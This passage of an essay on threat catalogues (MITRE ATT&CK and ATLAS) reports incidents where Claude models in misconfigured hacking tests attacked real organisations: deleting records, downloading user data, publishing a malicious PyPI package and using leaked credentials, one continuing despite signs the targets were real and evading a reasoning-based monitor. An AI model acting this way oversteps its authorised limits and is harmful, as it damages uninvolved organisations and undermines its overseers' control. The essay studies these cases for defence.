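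Anthropic is right that a list of techniques hides a model's autonomy, but it doesn't follow that autonomy should be a technique. ATT&CK has never had entries for an attacker's patience, budget or number of staff, although these all affect how dangerous the attacker is. A technique should help a defender find or prevent something. Malware that contacts a language model meets this standard because the traffic is visible. A model's decision to scan one server before another usually doesn't, because the victim sees the same scan whether a person or a model chose the order.

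The AI company can see the decision, though, as Anthropic did. If MITRE wants to record autonomy, the campaign entry would be a better place than the matrix. MITRE could state there how much of the work a model did and who observed it, without adding a technique that most defenders cannot detect.

### Intrusions with no malicious person behind them

Both catalogues assume that somebody is attacking. Most of ATLAS's tactic definitions begin "The adversary is trying". *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes four cases that test this assumption.

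In each case Anthropic was testing a Claude model's hacking skills. The model had to find secret text on a fictional target's computer and was told in its instructions that it was in a simulation without internet access. The company that built the tests had misconfigured them, so the internet was available. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name resembled the fictional target's, downloaded user data and deleted records. An internal research model broke into other organisations' accounts but stopped once it recognised that they were real. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task.

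The most serious case involved Claude Mythos 5. Its actions fit Enterprise's tactics quite easily:

| What the model did | Enterprise tactic |
|---|---|
| Registered a disposable email address and an account on PyPI, a public site for Python software | Resource Development |
| Published a malicious package, which 15 systems installed | Initial Access; Execution |
| Obtained credentials that one of the systems leaked | Credential Access |
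| Used them to enter a security company's database | Initial Access, or Lateral Movement |

The assumption of an outside attacker holds for the security company. Someone it didn't know used stolen credentials to enter its database, and the company would investigate and respond the same way to a criminal. A human penetration tester who attacked the wrong company by mistake would leave similar traces, which ATT&CK could also describe.

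ATLAS assumes that an adversary attacks the AI system. That assumption fails for Anthropic, where the intrusion began, because nobody had attacked Claude. The people running the test had asked for a break-in, but not at these organisations. All 68 ATLAS case studies list the actor as a person, an organisation or unknown, and none lists a model. MITRE's two labels, "exercise" and "incident", wouldn't help either, because each of these cases was an exercise that became an incident.

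Tactics record the reason for an action. The model's immediate reasons are clear enough from what it did, as they usually are with people. It registered an email address to open an account, and opened the account to publish the package. Its overall reason is less certain. In July, Anthropic said Claude seemed to attack real targets because it believed they were simulated. By September, the company thought this claim had relied too heavily on Claude's written reasoning. When researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 case with stronger signs that the systems were real, the model mostly carried on and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

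Anthropic attributes the incidents to biased reasoning and recklessness in pursuit of the task. It found no goals beyond the task and no attempt to hide. An ATT&CK record would leave out most of this, but because it describes actions rather than the attacker's account of them, it would also avoid an error made by one of Anthropic's own tools. A monitor that read Mythos 5's reasoning would have missed the attack because it accepted the model's claim that everything was simulated. Anthropic's new live monitors, designed to block such behaviour, reliably caught it.

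The most useful defence, cutting the tests off from the internet, was also outside the matrix. Anthropic believes that the incidents would not have happened if this had been done as planned. In *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, written for the security company Sophos, McKerchar calls an earlier case, in which an OpenAI test agent got into Hugging Face's systems, more of a containment story than an attacker story. He sees the same lessons in Anthropic's incidents.

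Containment is not a complete solution, because some agents need internet access to be useful. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions in a separate UK AI Security Institute test, in which it was deliberately given internet access. The line between a person's attack and a model's is also not always clear. Dragos' *AI-Assisted Compromise of Mexican Water Utility with OT Implications* reports that a criminal directed the intrusion, but Claude identified the utility's industrial systems without any prompting about them.

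MITRE could handle such cases without new tactics by recording who set the task, what they authorised and which steps the model chose itself. The victim's record would stay the same. The developer's record would show whether the developer was dealing with an attacker, a badly isolated test or a model that exceeded its instructions.
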